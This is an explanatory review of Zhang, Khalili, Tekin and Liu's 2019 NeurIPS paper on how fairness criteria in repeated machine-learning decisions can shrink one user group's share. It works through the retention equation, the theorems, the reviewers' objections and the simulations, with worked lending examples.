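# "Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making" (Zhang, Khalili, Tekin and Liu, 2019): fairness rules and who stays

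## What does the paper ask, and how does it model people who leave?

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* is a paper on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat different groups of people acceptably. Xueru Zhang, Mohammad Mahdi Khalili, Cem Tekin and Mingyan Liu published it in 2019 in the proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Zhang and Khalili contributed equally. Tekin worked at Bilkent University in Ankara, and the other three worked at the University of Michigan.

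Most earlier work on fairness checked whether a decision rule met a statistical standard, such as equal approval rates for two groups, on the population at a single moment. Zhang and colleagues consider a system that meets its standard at every step, while the people it serves badly can leave. They ask whether the mix of users holds steady or one group gradually drops out.

The paper's opening example is speech recognition. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Google Home work better for native English speakers than for non-native speakers. If some non-native speakers stop using the product, they also stop supplying recordings. The company then retrains its system on data with a larger share of native speakers, and the next version serves the remaining non-native speakers worse than the last one did.

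For the accent gap, the paper cites a 2018 South China Morning Post article, *Amazon's Alexa and Google Home show accent bias*. In it, a student in Vancouver who grew up in Colombia asks Alexa to turn the music off, and the volume goes up. The Washington Post had recruited two research teams to test the devices with thousands of commands from more than 100 people in 20 cities. According to VentureBeat's *Alexa and Google Assistant are 30% less likely to understand non-American accents*, accuracy for Chinese, Indian and Spanish accents was about 80%.

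Newer systems have not reliably closed the gap. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard accent with the accent the systems handled worst. The average difference in word error rate ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets. So the premise that systems serve groups unequally still holds, but error rates alone can't show whether anyone quits because of them.

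### Thresholds, losses and four fairness rules

The mathematics is easier to follow with a lender than with a voice assistant. Each applicant belongs to group a or group b and has a score x and a true label Y, which the lender cannot see. Y is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would default. The lender needs a classifier, a rule that sorts people into two classes using what the lender can observe. Here the rule is a threshold θ, and anyone with x ≥ θ gets a loan.

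This rule can go wrong by refusing someone who would have repaid or by approving someone who then defaults. Zhang and colleagues count both mistakes equally, so the loss of a group is simply the share of its members whom the rule classifies wrongly:

L_k(θ) = g_k^1 · Pr(x < θ | Y = 1, group k) + g_k^0 · Pr(x ≥ θ | Y = 0, group k)

The letter k stands for either group, g_k^1 is the fraction of group k who would repay, and g_k^0 is the fraction who would default. Raising the threshold means refusing more people who would repay and approving fewer who would default. The threshold with the smallest loss lies between the extremes, and it generally differs between the groups because their scores follow different distributions.

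The paper compares four fairness criteria, each of which ties the two thresholds θ_a and θ_b together:

- Shared threshold, which the authors call "Simple": θ_a = θ_b. The lender approves everyone who scores at least 650, whichever group they come from.
- Statistical parity: Pr(approved | group a) = Pr(approved | group b). If 40% of applicants in group a get loans, so do 40% in group b.
- Equal opportunity, in this paper's version: Pr(approved | Y = 0, group a) = Pr(approved | Y = 0, group b). If one in ten would-be defaulters in group a gets a loan, so does one in ten in group b.
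- Equalized loss: L_a(θ_a) = L_b(θ_b). If the lender misjudges 10% of group a, it misjudges 10% of group b, in whatever mixture of wrong refusals and bad loans.

Zhang and colleagues define equal opportunity as equal false positive rates, meaning that would-be defaulters have the same chance of getting a loan in both groups. This differs from the original definition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Zhang and colleagues use the 2016 meaning in their own introduction, and they remark in a footnote that the name can cover either rate and that the analysis is essentially the same. The claim about the analysis holds mathematically, since swapping the names of the two classes turns one condition into the other. In a survey published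 a few months later, *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms*, Zhang and Liu (2020) put the true positive rate in the definition and moved the alternatives to a footnote.

For borrowers, though, the two versions can give very different results. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan. In group a, 60 would repay and 40 would default, and the lender refuses 6 of the repayers and approves 4 of the defaulters. In group b, 30 would repay and 70 would default, and the lender refuses 9 of the repayers and approves 7 of the defaulters. The lender approves 10% of would-be defaulters in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity as the 2019 paper defines it. Yet it approves 90% of repayers in group a and 70% in group b. It also fails statistical parity, because it approves 58% of applicants in group a and 28% in group b, and equalized loss, because its error rates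 are 10% and 16%.

### The decision at a single step

At each time step t the decision maker solves what the authors call the one-shot problem:

minimize α_a(t) · L_a(θ_a) + α_b(t) · L_b(θ_b), subject to the chosen fairness criterion

Here α_k(t) is group k's current share of all users, and the two shares add up to 1. The sum is the average loss over all users, so a larger group counts for more. With shares of 80% and 20%, the decision maker will accept up to four extra percentage points of loss in the small group to reduce the large group's loss by one point.

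Without a fairness criterion, the groups' shares α_a and α_b would not matter in this set-up, because the lender could choose the best threshold for each group separately. The shared threshold, statistical parity and equal opportunity all require the lender to raise both thresholds if it raises one. In general, it therefore cannot use the best threshold for both groups at once, and the shares determine which group's threshold is closer to its best.

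In the speech example, a voice assistant serves a small group badly partly because its engineers have few recordings to learn from. In the theorems, the decision maker knows both groups' score distributions exactly, so a group's shrinking doesn't leave too little data about it and only reduces its weight in the average.

The solution is a one-shot fair decision. At each step, the decision maker picks the best pair of thresholds for the present users without considering who will be there next time, then solves the problem again at the next step with the groups' new shares of users.

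### Staying, leaving and arriving

What links one step to the next is the retention equation:

N_k(t+1) = N_k(t) · π_k(θ_k(t)) + β_k

N_k(t) is the expected number of users from group k at step t, and θ_k(t) is the threshold that the decision maker applies to them. The retention rate π_k is the probability that a current user stays until the next step. It depends on the threshold because the threshold determines how well the group fares. β_k is the expected number of newcomers. Zhang et al. hold β_k constant in the analysis but note that their main conclusion still holds if arrivals are random. Dividing N_k(t+1) by the total number of users gives the group's new share α_k(t+1), which is used in the next one-shot problem. They measure representation disparity, the imbalance between the groups, by the ratio α_a(t)/α_b(t).

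It helps to see what the equation does when retention stays constant. The group stops changing once departures equal arrivals. Call that size N*, so that N* = N* · π_k + β_k, and solve:

N* = β_k / (1 − π_k)

Subtracting this fixed point from both sides of the retention equation gives N_k(t+1) − N* = π_k · (N_k(t) − N*). Each step multiplies the gap between the group's size and N* by π_k, so if the retention rate is below 1, the group approaches N* from any starting size.

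When retention is high, a small difference in it greatly changes the group size the formula gives. With 1,000 newcomers per step, a group that keeps 80% of its users settles at 5,000, one that keeps 90% at 10,000, and one that keeps 95% at 20,000. In the full model, retention changes over time because the thresholds depend on the groups' shares, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this widens the gap between the groups' sizes under three of their four criteria.

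Under the same equation, a group with steady arrivals always has at least β_k members, the latest newcomers. Its share can approach zero only if the other group grows without limit, which requires the other group's retention rate to approach 1. The warning in the paper's abstract about groups "diminishing entirely from the sample pool" therefore seems too strong for the basic model, unless arrivals also dwindle to zero.

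Zhang and colleagues analyze two reasons for leaving. One is error: users drop a speech recognizer or a medical diagnostic tool that keeps getting things wrong. They write this as π_k = ν(L_k), where ν is some strictly decreasing function, the same for both groups. The other is what they call intra-group disparity. Their example is financial assistance, where people expect awards to go to the qualified members of their group more than to the unqualified. The measure is

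D_k = Pr(Y = 1 and approved | group k) − Pr(Y = 0 and approved | group k)

and retention is π_k = w(D_k), with w strictly increasing. A group whose loans go mostly to people who can repay them has a high D_k, and its members tend to stay.

These sound like two different motives, but a footnote in the paper shows how close they are. The qualified people who get approved are all the qualified people minus those whom the lender wrongly refuses. Substituting that into the definition gives

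D_k = g_k^1 − (wrongly refused share) − (wrongly approved share) = g_k^1 − L_k

As long as the distributions stay fixed, g_k^1 is a constant, so D_k is a constant minus the group's loss. The second reason for leaving therefore adds less generality than its name suggests, but it does add something because the constant can differ between groups. In the lending example, D_a is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 and D_b is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. If the lender also cut group b's loss to 10%, D_b would rise only to 0.20, and members of group b would still leave faster.

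The paper's description of the model includes a third motive. A loan or job applicant may stay if approved and leave if refused. Retention then depends on the approval rate, which is not a function of the loss, and the theorem about the two reasons above does not cover this case.

### What came from earlier work

The idea of a group that shrinks because a system fails it was a year old. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, had written down the same retention equation, with retention a decreasing function of loss, and had used the same speech-recognition story. They showed that a developer who keeps retraining a model to minimize average loss can turn an initially fair model into an unfair one, which they called disparity amplification. (By "representation disparity" they meant something other than the 2019 paper does: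 low loss on average alongside high loss for a small group.)

In one of the paper's examples, half the users sit at −1 and half at +1, and the model must choose a single number θ for everyone, with a loss equal to the squared distance. The average loss is lowest at θ = 0, which gives both halves the same loss. If the group at −1 becomes slightly larger by chance, the best θ shifts a little toward −1. That group's loss falls, the other's rises, and the next round starts from a larger imbalance. With a retention rate of e^(−loss), each round multiplies a small imbalance by 3/e, or about 1.10, so even a slight disturbance moves the system away from the fair state.

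Hashimoto and colleagues proposed controlling the loss of the worst-off group instead of minimizing the average loss. Online services often do not know which group a user belongs to, so they used distributionally robust optimization. This method minimizes the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original, which in practice gives extra weight to examples the model handles badly. They proved that this worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss of every group above a chosen minimum size. In a simulation with two groups, the minority's accuracy under ordinary training collapsed on most runs after about 300 rounds, while under the robust method it stayed at about 80%. They called the method unsuitable for loans or admissions, where the groups that matter are known demographic ones and may differ from the high-loss users the method finds.

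Zhang and colleagues start from those known groups. Their model allows a different threshold for each group and imposes a fairness criterion at every step, whereas the 2018 model gave everyone the same classifier and imposed no such criterion. They also let the population change in response to the decisions. In one variant, the qualified and unqualified members of a group leave at different rates, which changes the group's composition. In the other, members whom the rule increasingly misjudges try to change their features until it classifies them correctly more often.

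In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) also studied how fairness criteria affect groups after a decision. They found that requiring either equal selection rates or equal true positive rates can raise a group's mean credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Their model follows scores over one round of lending and does not include people leaving.

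## Why can a fairness rule make one group's share shrink?

A group's share of the users is its weight in the average loss, and the weights determine which thresholds the decision maker picks. The thresholds determine each group's loss, and the losses determine how many people stay. Those who stay and the newcomers determine the shares at the next step. An early version of the paper, *Long Term Impact of Fair Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019), describes this feedback loop. The NeurIPS version breaks the loop into separate theorems.

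### Once round the loop

The following illustration is not in the paper. A system has 100 users from each group and gains 100 newcomers from each group at every step. Retention is 1 minus the loss, so if the rule misjudges 20% of a group, 20% of the group leaves. Both groups face one shared threshold θ between 0 and 1, and their losses are

L_a = 0.10 + 0.40(1 − θ)²

L_b = 0.05 + 0.40θ²

Group a does best at θ = 1, where the rule misjudges 10% of its members. Group b does best at θ = 0, where the rule misjudges 5%. The decision maker minimizes α_a · L_a + α_b · L_b. Setting the derivative to zero gives α_a(1 − θ) = α_b · θ. Because the shares α_a and α_b add up to 1, the best threshold is θ = α_a, group a's share.

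At the start, group a's share is 50%, so the threshold θ is 0.5. Group a loses 20% of its 100 users and group b loses 15% of its 100, which leaves 80 and 85. Newcomers bring the groups to 180 and 185, so group a's share falls to 49.3%. The decision maker therefore lowers the threshold to 0.493, which is a little farther from the best threshold for group a, and the gap between the losses widens.

| Step | Users in a | Users in b | Share of a | Loss in a | Loss in b |
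|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 180 | 185 | 49.3% | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 244 | 258 | 48.6% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| 11 | 418 | 604 | 40.9% | 24.0% | 11.7% |
| Limit | 244 | 1,794 | 12.0% | 41.0% | 5.6% |

Everyone faces the same threshold at every step, and group a still goes from half of the users to about an eighth.

### Why the share keeps falling

A group's share can keep shrinking because a smaller share leads to a larger loss. Zhang and colleagues state this as the monotonicity condition: when a group's share rises, the next decision raises that group's retention rate and lowers the other group's.

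Theorem 1 adds two conditions on how the system starts. The initial group sizes must be in the same proportion as the arrivals, N_a(1)/N_b(1) = β_a/β_b, and both groups must grow in the first step, which always happens if the system starts nearly empty. If group a then has the lower retention rate, its share falls at every step, its retention rate keeps falling, and group b's retention rate keeps rising. If the two retention rates start out equal, the shares never change.

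The starting conditions are there because newcomers can mask a retention gap. From one step to the next, a group's size grows by the factor π_k + β_k/N_k, so group a's share falls exactly when

π_b − π_a > β_a/N_a − β_b/N_b

If the initial group sizes match the arrivals, the right-hand side is zero, so the group with the lower retention rate loses share. After that, arrivals help the group that lost share, because the same 100 people are a larger addition to a smaller group. At step 2 of the illustration, arrivals add 55.6% to group a and 54.1% to group b. Group a's advantage of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than the retention gap of 5.5 points, so its share still shrinks.

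The proof of Theorem 1 shows by induction that the retention gap makes group a's share fall at every step. Zhang and colleagues first assume that both retention rates stay the same for one more step and use an algebraic lemma to show that group a's share can't rise in that case. Under the monotonicity condition, the actual gap is wider, so the share strictly falls. The lemma requires group b to still be smaller than the size at which its departures would equal its arrivals, and the condition on early growth guarantees this.

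Other starting points can break the pattern, at least for a while. If group a in the illustration began with 10 users and group b with 100, group a's share would rise from 9% to 35% in one step, even though it would keep only 57% of its users while group b would keep 95%.

Theorem 2 explains why a decision maker who minimizes average loss will normally meet the monotonicity condition. It assumes that a group's retention rate falls as its loss rises, and that a change in the shares changes the losses. The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose group a's share falls and, contrary to the theorem, its loss falls too. Group b's loss must then have risen, because otherwise the new decision would have been better for both groups and the decision maker would have chosen it earlier. Switching to the new decision therefore lowers group a's loss by some amount G and raises group b's by some amount C.

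- Under the old shares, the decision maker preferred the old decision. The gain was not worth the cost: α_a · G ≤ α_b · C, so C/G ≥ α_a/α_b.
- Under the new shares, α′_a and α′_b, the decision maker preferred the new decision. The gain was worth the cost: α′_a · G ≥ α′_b · C, so C/G ≤ α′_a/α′_b.

But group a's share fell, so α′_a/α′_b is smaller than α_a/α_b, and C/G can't be both at least the larger ratio and at most the smaller one. Group a's loss must therefore rise when its share falls, and group b's must fall, because otherwise the old decision would still be better for both groups. The argument doesn't require θ to be a single number, because it only compares the same fixed set of permitted decisions under two different weightings. It therefore also covers classifiers with many inputs.

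### Where the thresholds and shares settle

Zhang and colleagues return to the case of a single score to describe the decisions in more detail. Under Theorem 3, the best pair of thresholds is unique and satisfies α_a/α_b = Ψ(θ_a, θ_b). The function Ψ depends on the fairness criterion, but it always increases with both thresholds. For a shared threshold, Ψ is the harm to group b from raising the threshold slightly, divided by the benefit to group a, where a is the label for the group that would benefit. As group a grows relative to group b, the decision maker accepts more harm per unit of benefit and raises both thresholds.

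This requires that, over the range where the scores of repayers and defaulters overlap, the density of repayers strictly increases with the score and the density of defaulters strictly decreases. For bell-shaped distributions, that means the two classes are fairly well separated. Reviewer 1 of the paper at NeurIPS called the assumptions "fairly restrictive" but found them technically illuminating. The conclusion also holds in at least one case that violates this assumption. The early version of the paper treats uniform distributions, where the thresholds can take only finitely many values, and shows that they move through those values in one direction and then stop.

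Theorem 4 puts the pieces together. With fixed score distributions, and with people leaving because of errors or intra-group disparity, a shared threshold, statistical parity and equal opportunity all meet the monotonicity condition. Given the starting conditions of Theorem 1, the shares and thresholds then move steadily in one direction and converge. Each group's size approaches β_k/(1 − π_k), so the ratio of the shares approaches

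(β_a/β_b) · (1 − π_b)/(1 − π_a)

with the retention rates that the final thresholds produce. In the illustration, arrivals are equal and the final departure rates are 5.6% for group b and 41.0% for group a. The ratio is 0.136, which makes group a 12% of the users.

### A falling share and a vanishing group

Constant arrivals keep a group from "diminishing entirely", as the abstract puts it, and one of the paper's lemmas further limits how far its share can shrink. Whatever the shares are, the decision maker never moves the thresholds past the point that is best for the group gaining share. In the illustration, group a's loss therefore can't exceed 50% and group b's can't drop below 5%. As a result, group a can't settle below 200 users, group b can't settle above 2,000, and group a's share can't settle below 9%.

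Group a even ends up with more people than it had at the start. It grows to about 418 users at step 11 and then shrinks to 244. According to a footnote in the published appendix, both groups always grow under this retention equation. The illustration is a counterexample, and score distributions that satisfy the paper's assumption can produce its loss curves. The theorems establish that the group's share falls, but its size can go up or down along the way. Reviewer 1 raised the reverse case and asked what would prevent both groups from shrinking to little more than their latest newcomers while the shares became more even.

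The stronger wording has persisted in later work. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls the mechanism a "sampling feedback loop" and warns that it might make one group disappear from the candidate pool. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) stays closer to the mathematics and describes one group shrinking to a small fraction of the active users, after which the mix stabilizes.

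### The losing group can be the larger one

Under Theorem 4 with error-driven departures, the group with the higher loss at the first step loses share, whether or not it is the minority. In Appendix L.2, Zhang and colleagues simulate a case in which group a has three times as many arrivals as group b. Group a still becomes marginal under some of the criteria, because the score distributions give group b the lower loss. Zhang and colleagues describe the one-shot decision as seeking to increase the smaller group's proportion to reduce the average loss. That wording is misleading, because the one-shot problem ignores future shares and the change in them is a side effect.

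Setting L_a equal to L_b at θ = α_a puts the illustration's tipping point at a group a share of 56.25%. If group a supplies 55% of the newcomers and starts with 55% of the users, its loss is 18.1%, compared with 17.1% for group b, and its share eventually shrinks to about 16%. If it supplies 60% of the newcomers, it has the lower loss and its share grows to about 80%. In the early version's simulation with statistical parity, a minor change in arrivals can also produce a very different mix in the long run.

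### Without coupled thresholds, the loop stops

Everything so far depends on the decision maker having to trade one group's loss against the other's. With separate, unlinked thresholds and known score distributions, it follows from the paper's equations that there is nothing to trade, and the shares drop out of the decision. This is the case that the proviso in Theorem 2 excludes, because the losses no longer respond to the shares. (Equalized loss escapes the loop for a related reason.)

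This helps answer one of Reviewer 2's complaints, that there was no meaningful comparison between the fairness criteria and having no criterion. With separate thresholds in the illustration, group a gets θ = 1 and group b gets θ = 0. Their losses stay at 10% and 5%, and they settle at 1,000 and 2,000 users. Group a's share still falls from 50% to 33%, because group b is easier to classify. But the gap in losses never widens, and both groups end up larger than under the shared threshold, where they settle at 244 and 1,794 users.

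Whenever people leave because of errors, no fairness criterion can make either group larger than it would be without one, because separate thresholds give each group the lowest loss it can have. A criterion can still raise or lower a group's share, however. If group a supplied exactly 56.25% of the newcomers, the shared threshold would keep it at that share, while separate thresholds would let it fall to 39%.

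The comparison also suggests that the harm comes from coupling the groups, which can happen without a fairness rule. For example, a company couples its user groups when it trains one speech recognizer for all of them.

The result also depends on the decision maker knowing the distributions. In Appendix L.4, Zhang and colleagues simulate a decision maker who has to learn from the users who remain, in a variant where errors also deter newcomers. As group a shrinks, the model trained on it has an additional loss from too few samples, and under the three coupled criteria the disparity grows faster than with perfect knowledge. A decision maker with separate thresholds could also have too few samples, so separating the thresholds removes the loop only in the idealized model.

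### When the decisions also change the people

Theorem 5 drops the assumption that each group's score distribution stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues consider two ways the distributions can change, both starting at the third step, after people have experienced a change in the decisions. Suppose group a's share is growing, so both thresholds are rising. The lender then refuses more people who would repay and approves fewer who would default.

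In one version, the class that the rule misjudges less than before, here the defaulters, becomes a larger fraction of its group. With more defaulters among the applicants, the lender raises both thresholds further than the change in shares alone would require. This set-up is odd for loans because it treats a refused defaulter as a well-served customer, but it makes sense for a diagnostic tool, where a correct negative is good service.

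In the other version, the mix of repayers and defaulters stays the same, but as the lender refuses more repayers, they work to raise their scores. This leaves fewer repayers in the range where their scores overlap with defaulters' scores. Raising the threshold within that range then excludes fewer repayers, so the lender raises it again.

Both changes speed up the loop, so the disparity grows faster than it would with fixed distributions. This result depends on the population changing slowly, because a change in the population also affects the losses directly, and that effect can work against the loop. The paper imposes two sufficient conditions, both requiring the direct effect to be smaller than the effect of moving the threshold. The first compares consecutive steps and ensures that the disparity keeps growing. The second compares each step with the same step under fixed distributions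 and ensures that the disparity grows faster. The paper gives credit scores as an example of something that changes slowly enough.

These conditions are hard to check because they involve thresholds that the system will produce later. A lender could not verify them from today's data without simulating the whole process. The step-by-step condition also becomes more demanding over time, because the thresholds move less and less as they settle, and the changes in the population have to shrink too.

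### How much of this was new, and how general is it?

Reviewer 2 argued that Hashimoto and colleagues had already implied the main result, pointing to their corollary about groups of equal size with equal losses. The corollary gives a condition under which that balanced state is unstable, so that a slight disturbance grows. The condition compares how strongly one group's loss reacts to a change in the weights with how strongly retention resists a change in loss.

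The objection is largely fair for the shared threshold, since that criterion amounts to one model for everyone, which the 2018 paper studied. The corollary is otherwise narrower than Theorem 1. It describes small disturbances around a balanced state, holds only when its inequality does, and assumes a strongly convex loss (one that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount). It does not show a share falling at every step. The 2018 paper also did not impose statistical parity or equal opportunity, and Reviewer 2 accepted that the new paper's main technical contribution was showing how such static criteria can fail to help.

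Reviewer 2 also objected that every conclusion concerned a single feature, a limit the 2018 model didn't have. Zhang and colleagues had asserted that their main conclusion also held with several features, but the reviewer doubted it and noted after their reply that they still hadn't provided the result. The meta-reviewer supported acceptance after some disagreement and asked them to incorporate the reviewers' suggestions. Theorem 2 in the published paper appears to be the missing result. Together with Theorem 1, it proves that a group's share can fall step by step under a classifier with any number of features.

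Theorems 3, 4 and 5 still apply only to a single score. For several features, the paper gives no equation for the best decision, no proof that it is unique, and no result about populations that change in response. Theorem 2 also assumes that people leave because of the same loss that the decision maker minimizes, so it doesn't cover a company that trains its model on one measure of error while its users react to another. Reviewer 2 had expected some setting with several features to satisfy the monotonicity condition, and said the question was whether the conditions were reasonable.

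More features can also reduce the conflict between groups that drives the loop. *Stay or Stray* (2026) analyzes a recommender system with two types of user, each described by several features. If the average features of the two types point in sufficiently opposite directions, and still do as the mix of users changes, the system can tell the types apart and converges to retaining both. This condition isn't necessary, so the system may also retain both types without it.

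## Which fairness rule keeps the groups in proportion, and at what cost?

A fairness criterion preserves the groups' shares if it equalizes whatever makes people leave. Zhang and colleagues draw this principle from their negative results. If people leave because of errors, a shared threshold, statistical parity and equal opportunity all fail to equalize what makes them leave.

Equalized loss keeps the groups in proportion to their arrivals. Both groups have the same loss and so the same retention rate π, and the size of group k approaches β_k/(1 − π). The ratio of the two sizes therefore approaches β_a/β_b, the ratio of the arrivals. Groups that start in that ratio stay in it.

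Requiring equal losses also removes the feedback loop, because the groups' shares no longer affect the decision. The average of two equal losses is the same whatever the shares are. The decision maker picks the lowest loss that both groups can have in common, and makes the same choice at every step as long as the score distributions stay fixed.

The paper's abstract warns about "commonly used" fairness criteria without naming them, but the warning applies to only three of the paper's four rules. The exception is equalized loss, which does not shrink a group when errors drive departures.

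### Other reasons for leaving

Reviewer 1 asked Zhang and colleagues whether equalized loss was a special case, or whether other reasons for leaving would also match a criterion that already exists. The retention equation gives a mixed answer. If arrivals are constant and both groups react to their treatment in the same way, the matches are:

| What drives departures | What has to be equal | Matching criterion |
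|---|---|---|
| Errors of either kind | Loss | Equalized loss |
| Being refused | Approval rate | Statistical parity |
| Wrong approvals of people with Y = 0 | False positive rate | Equal opportunity, as the paper defines it |
| Intra-group disparity | Qualified fraction minus loss | None of the four |

Equalizing intra-group disparity can, oddly, require a lender to misjudge one group much more often than the other. In the earlier lending example, 60% of group a and 30% of group b would repay, so the disparities match only if group a's loss is 30 percentage points higher than group b's. A lender who misjudges 5% of group b would have to misjudge 35% of group a to keep the groups' shares steady. Equalized loss would let group a's share grow.

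### Deriving a rule from the dynamics

For cases without a ready-made criterion, Zhang and colleagues propose a general method. It starts from a model of how each group's size changes:

N_k(t+1) = Λ(N_k(t), factors that depend on θ_k, β_k)

The function Λ can include several reasons for leaving, and can let the decisions affect arrivals too. For each pair of thresholds, the decision maker looks for a size Ñ_k at which the group stops changing. The pair qualifies only if that size is stable for both groups, meaning that a small deviation shrinks from one step to the next. (Formally, the derivative of Λ with respect to the group's size must lie between −1 and 1.) Among the qualifying pairs, the decision maker keeps those that minimize

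|Ñ_a/Ñ_b − β_a/β_b|

The surviving pairs then serve as the fairness constraint. The method assumes that the score distributions are fixed and that Λ is known. The paper leaves estimating Λ from real behaviour to future research.

Appendix K works through a linear example. Write r_k for the retention rate and s_k for the fraction of potential newcomers who actually join, both of which depend on the threshold:

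N_k(t+1) = N_k(t) · r_k + β_k · s_k

The group stops changing at Ñ_k = β_k · s_k/(1 − r_k). The long-run sizes therefore match the arrival ratio exactly when

s_a/(1 − r_a) = s_b/(1 − r_b)

If everyone joins, s_k is 1 and the condition reduces to equal retention. With departures driven by errors, that is equalized loss again.

The paper applies the formula to lending. It describes applicants as staying if they get a loan, with the error rate influencing whether new people apply. But the printed formula makes retention fall as the approval rate rises, which is the reverse of that description. For the lender who approves 58% of group a and 28% of group b, with error rates of 10% and 16%, assume each group has 100 potential newcomers per step. If retention equals the approval rate, as in the description, the groups settle at about 214 and 117 users. With the printed formula and the paper's choice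 of ν(x) = 1 − x, they settle at about 155 and 300. The method is sound either way, but modelling departures with the wrong sign would lead it to favour the wrong group.

The appendix also has a quadratic example, N_k(t+1) = N_k(t)² · π_k + β_k, where members are more likely to stay in a larger group. The condition becomes β_a · π_a = β_b · π_b, so a group with twice the arrivals needs half the coefficient π_k. The retention rate in this model is N_k · π_k, and the condition again makes that rate equal for the two groups once the group sizes settle.

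An exact match may be impossible, so Zhang and colleagues define a relaxed version. The Δ-fair set contains every qualifying pair whose distance from the arrival ratio is at most Δ above the smallest distance available. With equal arrivals, an exact match available and Δ = 0.1, group a may settle at anything from 0.9 to 1.1 times the size of group b, or between 47% and 52% of the total. Larger tolerances are lopsided because the distance uses the ratio of a to b. With Δ = 0.5, group a's share may fall to 33% but group b's only to 40%, and these limits would switch if the group labels were swapped.

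Even a tight tolerance doesn't guarantee balance in the early steps, because the method constrains only the sizes at which the groups settle. Suppose both groups have 100 potential newcomers per step and start empty. In group a, 90% of them join and 55% of users stay from step to step. In group b, 60% join and 70% stay. Both groups settle at 200 users, so the pair of thresholds is perfectly fair by this measure. But group a has 60% of the users after one step, 56% after three and still slightly more than half after ten. In their simulation of the lending model, Zhang and colleagues found that the shares always went out of balance at first, even with a very small tolerance.

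### What the simulations found

The main simulations use made-up scores drawn from truncated normal distributions, which are bell curves cut off at both ends. In group a, the average score is 4 for people with negative labels and 20 for those with positive labels. In group b, the averages are 8 and 27. Negative labels make up 40% of group a and 60% of group b. Retention is 1 minus the loss. In the runs that track the groups' shares over time, 20,000 people arrive at each step, with a ratio of group a to group b of 1:1, 3:1 or 1:3.

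Only equalized loss kept the groups in the same proportion as their arrivals. Under the other three criteria, group b came to make up most of the system, in some cases even when group a had more arrivals. Separate runs that varied each group's arrivals up to 10,000 per step showed the same pattern.

Group b does well because its scores are easier to separate. Calculated from the paper's settings, the lowest possible loss is about 6.9% for group a and 1.4% for group b. These figures swap two of the limits that the appendix lists for group b's distributions, because the listed order would leave no overlap between the two classes, while the swapped ranges fit the paper's assumptions. Under statistical parity, when Zhang and colleagues widened the spread of negative scores in group b, the group's loss rose and its retention fell.

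In the same settings, a company that monitors only the average loss might not notice the problem. With equal arrivals and a shared threshold, the average loss falls from about 5.8% to about 2.7%, while group a shrinks from half of the users to about 11%. The average improves largely because the people whom the system serves badly have left. Under equalized loss, the average loss stays at about 6.9%, so the company would choose the shared threshold.

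Appendix L changes the reason people leave, and in one variant equal opportunity is better at maintaining the groups' shares. The caption says the "false negative rate" drives departures, but the formula beside it integrates over scores above the threshold for people with negative labels, which gives the false positive rate. The formula fits the result, given how the paper defines equal opportunity. If false negatives drove departures, the appropriate definition would be the original one by Hardt and colleagues.

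In another variant, people with positive and negative labels each react to the error rate of their own class, and all four criteria fail. Equalized loss fails because two groups can have the same total loss but very different mixes of errors. Suppose 100 newcomers arrive in each group at every step, half of them with each label. Under a rule that misjudges 10% of each class, a group eventually reaches 1,000 people. A rule that misjudges 2% of the negatives and 18% of the positives also gets 10% of newcomers wrong, but the group eventually reaches about 2,780 because almost all the negatives stay.

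In the variant described earlier, where learning from the remaining users worsens the drift, the retention rate π_k applies to both current users and newcomers, so group k's size settles at β_k · π_k/(1 − π_k). With perfect knowledge of the distributions, equalized loss would still preserve the ratio between the groups.

### The income test

Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on Adult, a standard dataset of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The dataset doesn't record anyone leaving, so the researchers simulated departures with their own equation, in which retention again depended on errors, and gave both groups equal arrivals.

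On their conference poster, Zhang and colleagues list three ways of dividing the people: white and non-white, female and male, and US and non-US nationality. They compared a shared classifier, equal false positive costs, equal false negative costs and equalized loss. The groups' shares moved steadily in one direction before levelling off. The effect was much milder than with the made-up scores, and the plotted shares of group a all stayed between roughly 43% and 62% over 40 steps.

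Reviewer 2 had asked Zhang and colleagues for real data, and this test did not satisfy the request. The reviewer asked why there would be any dynamics in this setting and called the test "more of a proof of concept", which seems right. The test shows that ordinary classifiers with many features can produce loss gaps large enough to start the loop, which the theorems about a single score can't show. It provides no evidence that people in the group with the higher loss would leave.

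### Equal shares and smaller groups

The method for choosing a criterion compares only ratios, so it does not rule out the case that Reviewer 1 raised, in which both groups become very small while their ratio evens out. In the earlier illustration, with 100 arrivals per step in each group, the two groups can have equal losses at any level from 10% to 45%. Each group's long-run size then ranges from 1,000 users at 10% to 222 at 45%, and the shares are equal throughout. The decision maker chooses 10% because of the separate goal of minimizing average loss.

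Even the best version of equalized loss can require deliberately making the system worse for one group. Group a's loss can't go below 10%, so the decision maker has to raise group b's loss from 5% to 10% by moving group b's threshold from its best value of 0 to about 0.35. The table compares the groups' long-run sizes under three rules, for the illustration and for the paper's main simulation with 10,000 arrivals in each group. The paper reports shares and average losses rather than sizes, so the sizes here are derived from its model.

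| Rule | Illustration, a | Illustration, b | Simulation, a | Simulation, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 1,000 | 2,000 | 145,000 | 700,000 |
| Shared threshold | 244 | 1,794 | 85,000 | 660,000 |
| Equalized loss | 1,000 | 1,000 | 145,000 | 145,000 |

Group b has half as many users under equalized loss as under separate thresholds in the illustration, and about a fifth as many in the simulation. Group a gains no users in either.

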